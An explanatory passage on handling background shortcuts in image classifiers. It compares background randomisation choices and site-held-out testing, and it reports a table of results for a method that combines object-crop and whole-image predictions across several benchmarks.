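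To find $L$ and $G$ for a new task, a practitioner can train three versions of the model, with no, selective and full randomisation. The test images should come from whole sites left out of training, because random images from the training sites would make a model that memorises backgrounds look good. *Standing on Open Shoulders* gives the example of an earlier model that scored 95.6% at its training locations and 68.7% at new ones. The practitioner also needs a separate set of unusual scenes, even a small one, because an overall average will hide the results on them. If no such images exist, the practitioner has to decide by judging where people will use the model.

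Selective randomisation is a sensible starting point when the new sites will resemble the old ones and someone can identify which parts of the background will stay informative. Full randomisation is safer when the model may be used in a different region, or when the link between scene and label came from how people collected the data.

Another option is to classify the object and the whole picture separately, then combine the answers. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue against treating every link between an object and its scene as spurious. Their detector proposes regions that may contain the object. One network classifies the best crop, and another classifies the full picture. The method weights each answer by how strongly the detector responded to an object, then keeps the more confident one. The table gives accuracies for a small modern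 network, with the crop version trained further on crops.

| Test images | Whole picture | Crop only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 | 81.5 | 83.3 |
| Hard ImageNet (objects closely tied to their scenes) | 81.3 | 72.3 | 79.2 |
| FungiTastic (species of fungi) | 47.6 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.7 | 39.3 | 38.4 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that networks often get wrong) | 10.4 | 38.0 | 31.8 |
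| Spawrious | 37.9 | 94.3 | 83.0 |

Crops did worse on the first three rows, where the background is informative, and much better on the last three. Not all of these differences come from the background. On Hard ImageNet, part of the loss occurred because the detector picked the wrong region. On ObjectNet, cropping the middle of the picture gave 37.5%, so most of the gain there may come from enlarging the object.

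The combined method usually came close to the better of the two, and beat both on ImageNet and FungiTastic. But on Spawrious, where the test backgrounds point to the wrong breed, it was 11 points less accurate than the crop alone, because the network given the whole picture sometimes made wrong predictions with high confidence.
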